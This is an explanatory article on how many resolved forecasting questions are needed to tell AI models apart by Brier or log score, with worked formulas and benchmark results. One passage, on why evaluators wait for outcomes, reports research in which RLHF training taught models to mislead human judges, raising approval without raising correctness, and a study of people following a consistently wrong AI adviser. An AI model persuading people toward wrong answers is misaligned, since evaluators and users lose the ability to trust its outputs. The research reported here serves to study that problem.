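# Resolution delay and statistical power when AI models are compared by their forecasts

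## Scoring AI models on questions about the future

A forecasting question asks whether an event will happen by a stated date, and the forecaster answers with a probability. Meteorologists have had a standard way of scoring such answers, the Brier score, since Glenn Brier published it in 1950. In recent years researchers have put such questions to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and compared the models by how close their probabilities came to the outcomes. The models cannot have memorised the outcomes of events that have not yet happened. But a single outcome is weak evidence about a single probability, so a comparison needs many questions, and each can be scored only once its outcome is known. Developers now release new models weeks or months apart, so by the time a year-long test ends, few people may still use the models it compared.

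### One question from start to finish

*Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) gives an example question dated 1 July 2026: will the first estimate of British economic growth for the second quarter of the year exceed the 0.6% first published for the first quarter? Its resolution rule names the source that decides the answer, the Office for National Statistics release of 13 August. Without the word "first", the question could later have two answers, because statistics offices revise their growth figures.

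Suppose that on 1 July model A answers 70% and model B answers 90%. Nobody can tell which model did better until the figure is published 43 days later. The question is then resolved, meaning that its outcome is known, and anyone can score both forecasts.

Those 43 days are the resolution delay, the time between making a forecast and learning the outcome. The horizon is the time between the forecast and the event itself. The two are often the same, but a question about the number of riots in October can't be resolved until someone has counted them, which makes the delay longer than the horizon. The horizon also affects how hard a question is. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), which describes the forecasting benchmark Prophet Arena, notes that the same event can be highly uncertain a week ahead and almost settled a few hours before. The benchmark leaves out forecasts from the last three hours.

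### The Brier score and the log score

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, averaged over questions, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The log score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, also averaged over questions. Lower is better for both.

| Score | Does growth exceed 0.6%? | Model A (70%) | Model B (90%) | B minus A |
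|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | Yes | 0.09 | 0.01 | −0.08 |
| Brier | No | 0.49 | 0.81 | +0.32 |
| Log | Yes | 0.36 | 0.11 | −0.25 |
| Log | No | 1.20 | 2.30 | +1.10 |

The last column shows the paired difference, which is the difference between two models' scores on the same question. B's bolder forecast beats A's by 0.08 in Brier score if growth exceeds 0.6% and loses by 0.32 if it does not, so on questions like this one B has to be right four times for every miss to match A. Under the log score, the ratio is slightly above four. The worst possible Brier score is 1, but the log score has no upper limit, and a forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens scores infinity. Someone who answers 50% to every question gets a Brier score of 0.25 whatever happens, and researchers commonly treat that score as the sign of an uninformed forecast.

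Neither score would be much use if a forecaster could improve it by shading the answer. A proper scoring rule is a score whose expected value is best when the forecaster states the probability it believes. For the Brier score the proof takes two lines. Let p be the true probability of the event and q the forecast. The score is (1 − q)² with probability p and q² with probability 1 − p, so

expected score = p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²

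= (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The forecaster controls only (q − p)², which is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise. The same algebra applies if a forecaster who does not know p uses its own belief instead. The log score is also proper, but the plain distance between forecast and outcome is not. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds show in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* that the best policy under a distance score is to answer 0% or 100% every time. If a forecaster believes the probability is 70%, answering 70% gives an expected distance of 0.42 from the outcome, while answering 100% gives 0.30.

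Kučinskas and colleagues proposed the Brier Index, 100 × (1 − √Brier score), as a more readable number. It became the headline figure of the ForecastBench leaderboard in March 2026. They first described it as strictly proper. A reader objected that for a single question it depends only on the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, and the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, conceded the error. The index and the Brier score rank models in the same order on any one set of questions, but *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) points out that averaging the index over two sets can change the order.

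Forecasting skill cannot remove the other term, p(1 − p). If the true probability in the growth example was 70%, then A's forecast was perfect and its expected Brier score was still 0.21. B's was 0.25, no better than answering 50%. Yet B had a 70% chance of getting the better score on that question. Nobody can check the forecasts against p, because only the outcome, 1 or 0, is observed. In *Who has the best probabilities?*, a mathematician's account of football prediction tournaments, MacKay (2025) calculates how little skill affects scores under these conditions. A forecast that is ten percentage points off adds 0.01 to the expected Brier score, while typical scores are around 0.25. MacKay won the University of York's 2010 World Cup tournament, over 64 matches, by a margin of 0.002, and concludes that the win was probably luck.

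### Why wait for outcomes

Fixed exams and human votes on models' answers are quicker ways to compare two models. But exam questions and their solutions end up in training data, and a high score may then reflect memory. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger stress in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that future outcomes cannot be in any training data.

Votes have a different weakness, because a persuasive answer can win them without being correct. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained two language models on rewards that imitated human approval, then gave people three to ten minutes to judge whether each answer was right. The training raised the approval rate by 6.0 or 9.4 percentage points on questions about a long text, depending on the reward, and by 14.3 points on programming tasks, but the share of correct answers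 barely changed. In one version of the reading task, people accepted 41% of the wrong answers before the training and 65% after it.

Those models were small, with about seven billion parameters each, but newer work on human judges supports the same conclusion. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss reasoning questions with an AI adviser that had argued for the wrong answer in every earlier conversation. Participants who saw the correct answer after each conversation followed this adviser 21% of the time. Without that feedback, participants followed it 48% of the time, more often than they followed an adviser that had always been right (38%). *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) collects earlier findings that raters favour answers that are long, assertive or in agreement with them, even when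 their instructions concern something else.

Forecast scores measure only the quality of a model's probabilities, but they are hard to influence through persuasion, because no argument can change the figure that the statistics office publishes on 13 August.

### Dataset questions, market questions, and replay

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark that runs continuously. An automated system keeps a bank of open questions and draws a new set from it every two weeks. It collects the models' forecasts before the outcomes exist and updates a public leaderboard each night as outcomes arrive. The first sets had 1,000 questions, half of which combined two other questions. By October 2025, a round had 500 questions, split into two equal groups.

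ForecastBench generates dataset questions by applying a fixed template to regularly updated data series. One from September 2025 asked whether the Philippines would have more riots in the 30 days before 27 December than in an average 30 days of the past year. A template like this works for any country and date, and Karger and colleagues asked for forecasts on each dataset question at eight horizons, from 7 days to 10 years. Market questions come from prediction markets, where people bet on events, and from forecasting platforms, where they post probabilities. One from the same September round asked whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030. Each market question therefore has a crowd probability to compare with the models' forecasts. Until the question resolves, ForecastBench scores forecasts on it against the crowd's probability from the day before.

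Showing models a market's forecast can also spoil a comparison, because a model that copies the forecast gets a score that reflects the market's accuracy rather than its own. One of the two ForecastBench leaderboards lets models see the market's forecast. Bastani and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had largely copied it there, with a correlation of 0.994 between its answers and the market's.

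ForecastBench is a live evaluation, meaning that it scores forecasts made before the outcome existed. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, call this the gold standard but impractical for anyone who wants to evaluate models quickly. Many researchers therefore use replay, also known as backtesting or pastcasting, in which they ask a model about events that have already been decided but limit it to information from before them. The growth question comes from a replay. Wang and colleagues put 287 questions to agents built on eight models as though the date were 1 July 2026, let them search only material from before that date, and could score every answer at once. Replay is faster than live evaluation but risks leakage, in which information about the outcome reaches the model through its training data or search tools.

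### Significance and power

Suppose that after some months B has a lower average score than A. B may be the better forecaster, or the outcomes may have happened to favor B. Testing whether a coin is fair raises the same problem. A fair coin tossed 100 times should land heads about 50 times but seldom exactly 50, so the tester needs a rule for how lopsided a result must be to count as evidence of bias. The rule "biased if heads come up at least 61 times or at most 39 times" would call a fair coin biased about 3.5% of the time. A result's p-value (unrelated to the p above) is the probability that chance alone would produce a result at least as extreme. By convention, researchers call a result significant if its p-value is less than 5%.

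Statistical power is the chance that a test detects a real difference of a given size. For example, a test might call a coin biased if it lands heads at least 61 times in 100 tosses. A coin that truly lands heads 60% of the time would reach that threshold only about 46% of the time, so the test would miss the bias more often than it found it. Reaching 80% power, the usual target for researchers, would take around 200 tosses. A coin that lands heads 55% of the time is half as biased and would need nearly 800 tosses, about four times as many, for the same power.

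A result that is not statistically significant does not show that two forecasters are equally good. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professional forecasters at the forecasting platform Metaculus beat a team of the ten best AI bots by 0.26 points per question on the platform's own scale, with a p-value of 0.935. If the two teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that wide more than nine times in ten. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* describes several AI systems as statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. The p-values for these comparisons range from 0.14 to 0.41. Two equally good forecasters would often produce a p-value of 0.14, but so would two forecasters with a modest difference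 in ability if there were too few questions to detect it.

Whether forecasts can separate two models depends on the gap in their accuracy, the noise per question, and the number of questions resolved by a given date. The gap mattered in the early ForecastBench results. On 6,389 scored forecasts, the best entry, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had a statistically significant lead of 0.005 in Brier score over one built on GPT-4o, but its lead of 0.003 over one built on GPT-4 Turbo was not significant.

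Noise per question is how much the paired difference varies from question to question. Comparing forecasters on the same questions can reduce this noise greatly by removing the luck they share. When Karger and colleagues compared superforecasters with that same Claude model, the ranges of uncertainty around the two average scores overlapped (0.076 to 0.116 and 0.099 to 0.146), yet the paired comparison gave a p-value below 0.001. The noise that remains after pairing varies considerably with the forecasters. *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (2025), a study of whether deliberation among models improves their forecasts, used the same 202 questions in four set-ups. The standard deviation of the paired log-score differences ranged from 0.117 to 0.308, and the smallest true gap that the comparison would detect with 80% power rose with it, from 0.023 to 0.061.

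The number of resolved questions depends on how much time has passed since the models answered, so ForecastBench waits 50 days before adding a new model to its main leaderboard, to let enough questions resolve. If both models had answered 500 questions on 1 July, those with a one-week horizon could be scored by the middle of the month, and the growth question could be scored from 13 August. A question like the one about Mars might stay open until 2030.

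## How many resolved questions separate two models by Brier score

Before any questions resolve, an evaluator can estimate how many a comparison will need. The calculation starts from the difference between two models' scores on a single question.

### The paired difference on one question

Call model A's forecast q, model B's forecast q′ and the outcome X (1 or 0). The paired difference, B's Brier score minus A's, is

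(q′ − X)² − (q − X)²

= q′² − q² − 2X(q′ − q)

= (q′ − q)(q′ + q − 2X).

In the growth example, where q is 0.7 and q′ is 0.9, the last line becomes 0.2 × (1.6 − 2X), which gives the same −0.08 and +0.32 as before.

If the event has true probability p, then X averages p, and the expected difference is (q′ − q)(q′ + q − 2p). This equals (q′ − p)² − (q − p)², which is B's squared distance from the true probability minus A's. The unavoidable term p(1 − p) cancels because it appears in both models' expected scores.

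Chance now enters only through −2X(q′ − q). The variance of X is p(1 − p), and multiplying a random quantity by a constant multiplies its variance by the square of that constant, so

variance of the paired difference = 4p(1 − p)(q′ − q)².

If the true probability in the growth example was 70%, the standard deviation of the difference between the two models' Brier scores was 0.18, more than four times A's expected advantage of 0.04.

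The variance depends on how far apart the two forecasts are, regardless of their accuracy. *Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) proves the same formula for an AI agent and a market price. It also notes that if the agent copies the price, the difference in their Brier scores is always zero, which gives no information about the agent's skill.

### From the variance to a number of questions

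The true probability p of an event is unknown, but 4p(1 − p) is at most 1, which it reaches when p is 0.5. MacKay uses this to bound the effect of chance on an average over N questions. The standard deviation of the average paired difference is at most d/√N, where d is the root-mean-square difference between the two models' forecasts. If two models typically differ by 0.1, this bound is 0.01 over 100 questions, so a gap of more than 0.02 in their average scores is unlikely to be luck. An evaluator can calculate d on the day the models answer, before the questions resolve.

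A study planned for 80% power needs a larger true gap than that. A two-sided test at the 5% level calls a gap significant if it lies more than 1.96 standard errors from zero, the standard error being the standard deviation of the average. If the true gap were exactly 1.96 standard errors, the observed gap would fall short of the threshold half the time. Clearing the threshold 80% of the time takes a true gap another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.80 in all. Setting the true gap Δ equal to 2.80 standard errors and solving for the number of questions gives

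n = (z_α + z_β)² × 4p(1 − p) × d²/Δ²,

where z_α is 1.96, z_β is 0.84 and the first factor comes to 7.85. For events close to even odds, the formula gives these numbers:

| True gap in Brier score | Disagreement 0.10 | Disagreement 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 196 | 441 |
| 0.01 | 785 | 1,766 |
| 0.004 | 4,906 | 11,037 |

A forecaster who is off by ten percentage points on every question has an average Brier score 0.01 worse than a perfect forecaster's, so telling the two apart takes about 785 resolved questions.

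MacKay works out how often luck outweighs skill for such a pair when the true probabilities are 50%. The worse forecaster still finishes ahead in about 16% of tournaments with 100 questions and in about 2% of those with 400. Those odds may sound reassuring, but finishing ahead is much easier than finishing significantly ahead:

| Resolved questions | Perfect forecaster is ahead | Perfect forecaster is significantly ahead |
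|---|---|---|
| 100 | 84% | 17% |
| 400 | 98% | 52% |
| 785 | 99.7% | 80% |

Small studies also exaggerate the differences they do find. With 100 questions, the observed gap between these two forecasters has to reach almost 0.02 to be significant, which is twice the true gap.

The table is for events near even odds, but many forecasting questions are more lopsided. In the ForecastBench sample that *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* used, only 12% of the market questions resolved "yes". With that base rate, 4p(1 − p) cannot average more than about 0.42, which would reduce 785 questions to about 330 if the disagreement and the gap stayed the same. The actual reduction is probably smaller, because models tend to agree about which events are unlikely. Their disagreement is therefore likely to be concentrated on the uncertain questions, where 4p(1 − p) is close to 1.

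The formula can be rearranged to give the minimum detectable difference in Brier score, which is 2.80 × d/√n for events near even odds, where d is the disagreement between the two models' forecasts and n is the number of resolved questions. Once every question had resolved, a full ForecastBench round of 500 questions could detect a difference of 0.013 between models that disagree by 0.10. For the 6,389 forecasts in the early ForecastBench results, a disagreement of 0.15 would give a minimum detectable difference of 0.0053. This roughly fits those results, in which a lead of 0.005 was significant and a lead of 0.003 was not. All these figures are calculated as if the questions were independent, but related questions provide less information.

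### One-sided tests and the Foresight Arena figures

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov's benchmark uses questions from the prediction market Polymarket and measures how much better an agent's Brier score is than the market price's. They calculate that an agent needs 348 resolved questions to demonstrate an edge of 0.02, 1,392 for an edge of 0.01 and 5,567 for an edge of 0.005. They use the formula above, with even odds and a typical distance of 0.15 between the agent's forecast and the market price, but their test is one-sided, meaning they test only whether the agent is better than the market.

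A one-sided test at the 5% level has a threshold of 1.645 standard errors instead of 1.96. The first factor in the formula falls from 7.85 to 6.18, so a two-sided test needs 27% more questions:

| True gap | One-sided, as in Foresight Arena | Two-sided |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 348 | 441 |
| 0.01 | 1,392 | 1,766 |
| 0.005 | 5,567 | 7,064 |

The one-sided test is appropriate for testing whether an agent beats the market. When an evaluator compares two models, either could be better, so the two-sided figures apply.

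The leaderboard in *Foresight Arena* lists versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini, Grok and GLM, but its scores are simulated. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov use the names as placeholders for agents they plan to test. The simulation still illustrates the power calculation. It covers about 350 questions per agent, which is enough to detect an edge of 0.02, but three agents lead the market by 0.003 to 0.005 and none of these leads is significant.

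Nechepurenko and Shuvalov also suggest scoring only markets where the agent differs substantially from the crowd. They argue that the standard error is smaller there, but by their own variance formula it is larger. The suggestion could still work, because the gap in Brier score may grow faster than the standard error. If the agent is exactly right and the market is off by d, the gap is d² and the number of questions needed is 7.85/d², which falls from 785 to 196 as d rises from 0.10 to 0.20. If the agent is no more accurate than the market, larger disagreements only add noise.

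### What pairing saves

An evaluator could instead calculate a margin of error for each model's average score and compare the two averages. This adds the variances of the two sets of scores together. Pairing, as Miller explains in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), subtracts twice their covariance from that sum. If both models' scores have the same variance and a correlation of r, pairing multiplies the variance of the difference by 1 − r, and the number of questions needed falls in the same proportion. (Miller's worked example puts the saving at a third when r is 0.5, but the formula gives a half. The example then needs about 730 questions, not 969.)

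The correlation is high because a forecast's score depends mostly on the question. Almost every model scores well on nearly certain events, and every model that followed the evidence scores badly on upsets. Jenkins and Cardei (2026), in *Update Slope Is Bounded by Prior Calibration*, gave seven models briefings on 40 resolved questions from the forecasting platform Manifold. Differences between questions accounted for 85.2% of the variance in the forecasts' Brier scores, and differences between models accounted for 0.5%.

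Jenkins and Cardei acknowledge that seven models are too few to measure the model share precisely. The question share is more stable, staying between 83% and 90% when they left out any one model. In two other sets of 40 questions, where the model that wrote the briefings had access to the outcomes, the question share was 77% and 61% and the model share 3.2% and 7.5%. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* reports a similar analysis of 12 forecasting methods on 400 questions, with five runs each and scores on the Brier Index. The question accounted for 62.2% of the variance and the method for 2.7%.

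Pairing removes the variance that comes from the questions themselves. The remaining variance comes from randomness in the models' answers and from some questions suiting one model better than another. It was about 14% of the total in Jenkins and Cardei's main set and 35% in the larger analysis, so pairing should reduce the number of questions needed about sevenfold in the first case and about threefold in the second.

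Pairing two models' scores by question can change the conclusion of a comparison. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) tested six models on 3,000 resolved Polymarket questions, with no search tools and no context beyond the question. On 1,501 questions that resolved on or after 30 June 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 had a Brier score of 0.183 (95% interval 0.173 to 0.193), and its successor, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.192 (0.181 to 0.203). Treating the two averages as independent gives a margin of about 0.015 on the difference of 0.009, too wide to show which model was better. The paired interval runs from 0.001 to 0.017, so the newer model was significantly worse.

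Pairing roughly halved the margin of error in this example, which is equivalent to having three and a half times as many questions. Li and colleagues found that the squared errors of different Claude models on the later questions had an average correlation of 0.75. That implies a factor of four, which agrees well with this example.

Pairing helps less when models are compared on tests with right and wrong answers. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found that the paired variance on such tests is usually about as large as the variance of one model's scores, so pairing only halves the number of questions needed. One reason is that models give different answers when asked the same question twice. Wang found that this randomness usually adds more noise to a paired comparison than the choice of questions does, so an evaluator can gain a lot of power by running each model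 several times and averaging its scores.

Repeated runs also reduce noise in forecast comparisons. In *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, one agent built on Gemini 3.1 Pro gave forecasts on market questions that varied between runs, with an average standard deviation of 0.094. Two agents with that much randomness would differ by about 0.13 even if their average forecasts were identical. Averaging scores over five runs would reduce this part of the difference to 0.06. This takes more computing time but no extra waiting. It doesn't reduce the luck in the outcomes, because each event happens only once.

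### When a smaller gap needs fewer questions

According to the formula, halving the gap between two models' scores quadruples the number of questions needed to detect it. *The best forecasters agree with themselves*, by the forecasting company FutureSearch, concludes that detecting the next improvement will always take more questions than the last, because each generation of models leaves a smaller difference to detect. The rule holds only if the two models' forecasts disagree as much as before, and models that become more similar in accuracy may also become more similar in their forecasts.

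Suppose that model A's forecasts are typically 0.20 away from the true probabilities and model B's 0.21, both measured as root-mean-square errors. The true gap in Brier score is 0.21² − 0.20², or 0.0041. The disagreement also depends on r, the correlation between their errors:

d² = 0.20² + 0.21² − 2r × 0.20 × 0.21.

If the models' errors are uncorrelated (r = 0), d is 0.29 and the comparison needs about 39,000 questions. If r is 0.9, meaning the models mostly make the same mistakes, d falls to 0.09 and about 4,000 questions are enough. The table also includes a pair of models whose Brier scores differ by twice as much.

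| Error of A | Error of B | Correlation | True gap | Disagreement | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.22 | 0 | 0.0084 | 0.30 | 9,800 |
| 0.20 | 0.21 | 0 | 0.0041 | 0.29 | 39,000 |
| 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.9 | 0.0041 | 0.09 | 4,000 |

The first two rows follow the inverse-square rule. The last row has half the gap of the first but requires fewer than half as many questions. If the gap and the disagreement shrank by the same proportion from one generation to the next, the number of questions required would not change.

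It is hard to establish how similar real models' errors are, because nobody can observe the true probabilities. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) measures errors against outcomes instead. On 568 resolved Metaculus questions, the errors of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro had an average correlation of 0.77. Spiro concludes that the three models behave like a single forecaster with some noise added.

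That conclusion is too strong, because errors measured against outcomes include the randomness of the outcomes, which is the same for every model. If every event has even odds and two models' forecasts miss the true probabilities by 0.20 in unrelated ways, their errors against outcomes will still have a correlation of 0.86. A correlation of 0.77 is therefore compatible with models that make quite different mistakes.

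Subtracting one model's error from the other's cancels the outcome, so the disagreement between their forecasts can be calculated from Spiro's figures. It is about 0.25 for GPT-4o and Claude and 0.29 for GPT-4o and Gemini, well above the 0.10 and 0.15 in the first table. GPT-4o and Gemini had Brier scores of 0.183 and 0.182. If the true gap were 0.001, confirming it could take about 660,000 questions. These older models answered without search tools, and Spiro suspects that they already knew the outcomes of about a quarter of the questions, so newer agents that read the same news may disagree less.

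The disagreement also varies from pair to pair. In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) compared five models' forecasts on 113 questions from a Metaculus tournament to learn which models to combine. All five had similar scores. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 gave forecasts close to those of Gemini 3 Pro, while Grok 4 and a model the researchers had trained for forecasting differed from it more. For the same gap in accuracy, an evaluator would therefore need more questions to separate Gemini 3 Pro from Grok 4 than from GPT-5.

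The formula also omits the variation in the gap between two models from question to question, because it treats only the outcomes as random. One model may be better on elections and worse on stock prices, and another sample of questions would contain a different mix. Miller's sample-size formula has a separate term for this variation. In the example with errors of 0.20 and 0.21, assuming the errors are normally distributed, this term raises the number of questions needed from 39,000 to about 43,000, and from 4,000 to about 4,600.

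The increase can be larger if one kind of question strongly favours one model. In Li and colleagues' comparison of the two Opus models, the newer one scored 0.229 on geopolitical questions and the older one 0.102. These 34 questions were 2% of the set but produced about 30% of the overall gap. The two models scored almost the same on cryptocurrency questions. Someone who cares only about these questions can ignore this variation, but it matters for predicting which model will do better on the next set.

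### What published comparisons have separated

Comparisons on about 100 questions have seldom produced a clear ranking. *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026) tested seven models on 104 football matches and found no significant differences. Their Brier scores ranged from 0.506 to 0.546. Those scores were calculated over three possible results and run from 0 to 2, so the widest gap equals 0.02 on the usual scale of 0 to 1. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) compared five ways of organising a team of AI agents on 94 prediction markets. Seven of the ten pairwise differences had intervals that included zero, and none was significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

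FutureSearch compared the Brier scores of nine forecasting agents on far more questions, 1,430 that all nine had answered. It tested the agents by replay, letting them research a frozen copy of the web. It used a paired bootstrap, which repeatedly redraws the questions at random to see how much the average difference in score changes. Of the 36 pairs of agents, 22 differed significantly. An agent built on Claude Opus 5 was clearly the best. The next four, including two versions of an agent built on Claude Opus 4.8 and one built on Claude Fable 5, scored within 0.004 of each other, and no two of them differed significantly.

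The formula predicts this result. With a disagreement of 0.10, a set of 1,430 questions has a minimum detectable difference of 0.0074. The set could detect a gap of 0.004 with 80% power only if the disagreement between the agents' forecasts were about 0.05 or less. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) recommends that benchmarks report the number of questions they have divided by the number they need. For a gap of 0.004 and a disagreement of 0.10, FutureSearch's ratio would be 0.29.

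Yet FutureSearch detected gaps smaller than 0.004 on the same question set. It had a model revise each agent's forecasts to make them more consistent with one another, then compared the revised forecasts with the originals. The revisions improved the Brier score of an agent built on GPT-5.6 Sol by 0.0026 and that of one built on GPT-5.5 by 0.0027, both with p-values below 0.001. Most forecasts barely changed, so the paired differences in score varied little. By the same arithmetic as before, p-values that low imply that these differences had a standard deviation of at most about 0.03. Testing whether a small change to an agent helped can therefore take far fewer questions than comparing agents from two companies.

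Li and colleagues' five comparisons are between separately trained models, which is the harder kind. The table shows the second model's Brier score minus the first's, so a negative number means the second model was better.

| First model | Second model | Shared questions | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1,152 | +0.004 | −0.004 to +0.011 |
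| Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 1,501 | +0.009 | +0.001 to +0.017 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 32B | 1,502 | −0.024 | −0.035 to −0.014 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 1,152 | +0.004 | −0.005 to +0.014 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.1 | 1,502 | −0.003 | −0.011 to +0.004 |

The only significant improvement was between two sizes of Qwen2.5, a family of small open models from the Chinese company Alibaba. The widths of the intervals imply that the paired differences had standard deviations of 0.13 to 0.21 per question, and that the smallest true gap each comparison could detect with 80% power was between 0.011 and 0.015. Every gap between Claude models was smaller than that. The Opus gap of 0.009 was significant, but significant results below the minimum detectable difference tend to overstate the true gap.

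The intervals suggest that any improvement in Brier score from Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6 under these conditions was probably no more than 0.004. Sonnet 4.6 even had an advantage, because 480 of the questions resolved after Sonnet 4.5's training data ended but before Sonnet 4.6's did. To detect a true improvement of 0.004 with 80% power, Li and colleagues would have needed about 8,000 questions, seven times as many as they had.

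## Whether the log score separates models with fewer questions

The sample sizes so far are for the Brier score. The log score gives more weight to questions about unlikely events, so a comparison needs fewer questions if one of the two models' forecasts are close to the true probabilities. The reduction is modest, about 7% and 21% in the two cases worked out below, and the log score can need more questions than the Brier score when both models are wrong.

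### When every event has the same probability

Suppose every event in a set has true probability p, model A always answers p, and model B always answers p + e, where e is a small error. The table shows B's expected disadvantage per question and its variance. The log score entries are approximations for small e.

| Score | Expected gap | Variance | Gap squared ÷ variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | e² | 4p(1 − p)e² | e²/(4p(1 − p)) |
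| Log | e²/(2p(1 − p)) | e²/(p(1 − p)) | e²/(4p(1 − p)) |

The number of questions needed for 80% power is 7.85 divided by the last column, so it is the same for both scores. Switching from the Brier score to the log score multiplies both the gap and the standard deviation by 1/(2p(1 − p)), which is 10.5 for a 5% event and 2 for an event with even odds. The log score therefore penalizes an error of one percentage point much more heavily on the 5% event, as MacKay points out, but this doesn't reduce the number of questions needed on a set of 5% events.

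### When probabilities vary

In a set that mixes likely and unlikely events, the log score gives a question about a 5% event about five times as much weight, relative to one at even odds, as the Brier score does. This helps because the outcomes of unlikely events are less random, and less noisy measurements should count for more.

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality shows that no other weighting does better. Give each question's Brier difference a weight w. The squared ratio of signal to noise over the whole set is then

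(Σ w e²)² / Σ 4w² p(1 − p)e².

According to the inequality, the square of a sum of products is at most the product of the two sums of squares. Splitting w e² into w e√(p(1 − p)) and e/√(p(1 − p)) gives

(Σ w e²)² ≤ Σ w² p(1 − p)e² × Σ e²/(p(1 − p)).

The squared ratio is therefore at most ¼ Σ e²/(p(1 − p)), whatever the weights. It reaches this maximum when w is proportional to 1/(p(1 − p)), which is the log score's weighting. The Brier score weights all questions equally, so its ratio reaches the maximum only if p(1 − p) is the same for every question on which B errs.

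For example, suppose that A gives the true probability of every event. Half the events have a probability of 50%, and B's forecasts for them are off by 10 percentage points. The other half have a probability of 5%, and B's forecasts for them are off by 3 percentage points.

| Score | Average gap | Average variance | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | 0.00545 | 0.00509 | about 1,340 |
| Log | 0.01474 | 0.02947 | about 1,065 |

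The log score needs about a fifth fewer questions than the Brier score to separate the models. The unlikely events contribute 8% of the gap in Brier score but 32% of the gap in log score.

The direction of B's errors also matters, but the small-error approximation ignores it. An exact calculation shows that the log score needs about 1,110 questions to separate the models if B answers 8% for all the 5% events, and about 980 if B answers 2%. The log score penalizes underestimating an unlikely event more than overestimating it by the same amount. The Brier figure is the same in both cases.

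### The likelihood-ratio test

The log score's advantage also has a more general explanation. The difference between two models' total log scores is the logarithm of their likelihood ratio, which statisticians use to choose between two hypotheses about how data arose. This ratio is the product of the probabilities that model A gave to the outcomes that occurred, divided by the same product for model B.

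The Neyman–Pearson lemma (1933) states that when one exact hypothesis is tested against another, the likelihood-ratio test has the most power of any test with the same rate of false alarms. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) explains that a paired test on log scores uses the same sum as the likelihood-ratio test but has to estimate its threshold from the data. In a simulation where one of the two forecasts was exactly right, the log-score test came close to the theoretical maximum power.

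The lemma does not apply when both forecasters are wrong, as real models always are to some degree. *Model Comparison and Calibration Assessment* (2022), a guide for statisticians and actuaries, reports no known theorem that identifies the most powerful score in general, although its simulations favour scores based on likelihood. In a counterexample from *Forecaster's Dilemma*, a score built from Brier scores identified the better forecast more often than the log score did. The example used 100 observations from a distribution in which extreme values were fairly common, and both forecasts differed from that distribution.

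A small change to the example above also reverses the result. Suppose that on the 5% events both models are off by 1.5 percentage points in opposite directions, and each is higher half the time. These questions then provide no evidence about which model is better, but the log score still gives them five times the weight. Separating the models now takes about 1,600 questions with the Brier score and about 2,300 with the log score. The two models' forecasts are as far apart as before, so an evaluator could not tell from the forecasts alone which score would be more powerful.

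### A simulation with the log score

Nikos Bosse, who worked for Metaculus, simulated contests between a perfect forecaster and noisy ones. He drew 1,000 true probabilities uniformly between 0 and 1, drew an outcome for each, and repeated this 1,000 times. To create the noisy forecasts, he converted the true probabilities to log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), added normally distributed noise, and converted them back. He chose log-odds because moving from 94.5% to 99.5%, which raises the odds from about 17:1 to 199:1, is a much bigger change of mind than moving from 50% to 55%.

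Bosse compared forecasters' log scores with paired t-tests. Over 50 questions, a forecaster whose noise had a standard deviation of 1 beat the perfect forecaster about 8% of the time. One with half as much noise, whose forecasts were off by 6.5 percentage points on average, beat it about 24% of the time. Even with 100 questions, a fairly large difference in skill was statistically significant less than half the time.

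The formula for the log score gives nearly the same winning rates. It implies that 80% power would take about 200 questions for the noisier forecaster and about 750 for the other. The less noisy forecaster would take about 810 with the Brier score, so the log score needs only 7% fewer questions. The difference is small because the log score gives extra weight to unlikely events, where equal noise in log-odds produces small errors and the forecasters hardly differ.

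### Confident mistakes and clipping

These calculations assume that errors are small. A forecast of 0.1% for an event that happens receives a log score penalty of 6.9, ten times the penalty for a forecast of 50%. In the example where the log score needed 1,065 questions, A's expected lead over the whole set is about 16 points. If A once gave 0.1% to an event that happened while B gave it 5%, A's lead would shrink by 3.9 points, or a quarter. The same mistake would reduce A's expected lead in the corresponding Brier comparison by about 1%.

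A model can deserve such a penalty. If events to which it gives a 0.1% chance happen 1% of the time, it is badly overconfident, yet this barely affects its Brier score. But only about ten of the events in 1,000 such questions would happen, so the ranking would depend on a handful of outcomes. MacKay's department switched its football tournament to log scores after 2014, and some players who staked everything on the last matches finished with an infinitely bad score.

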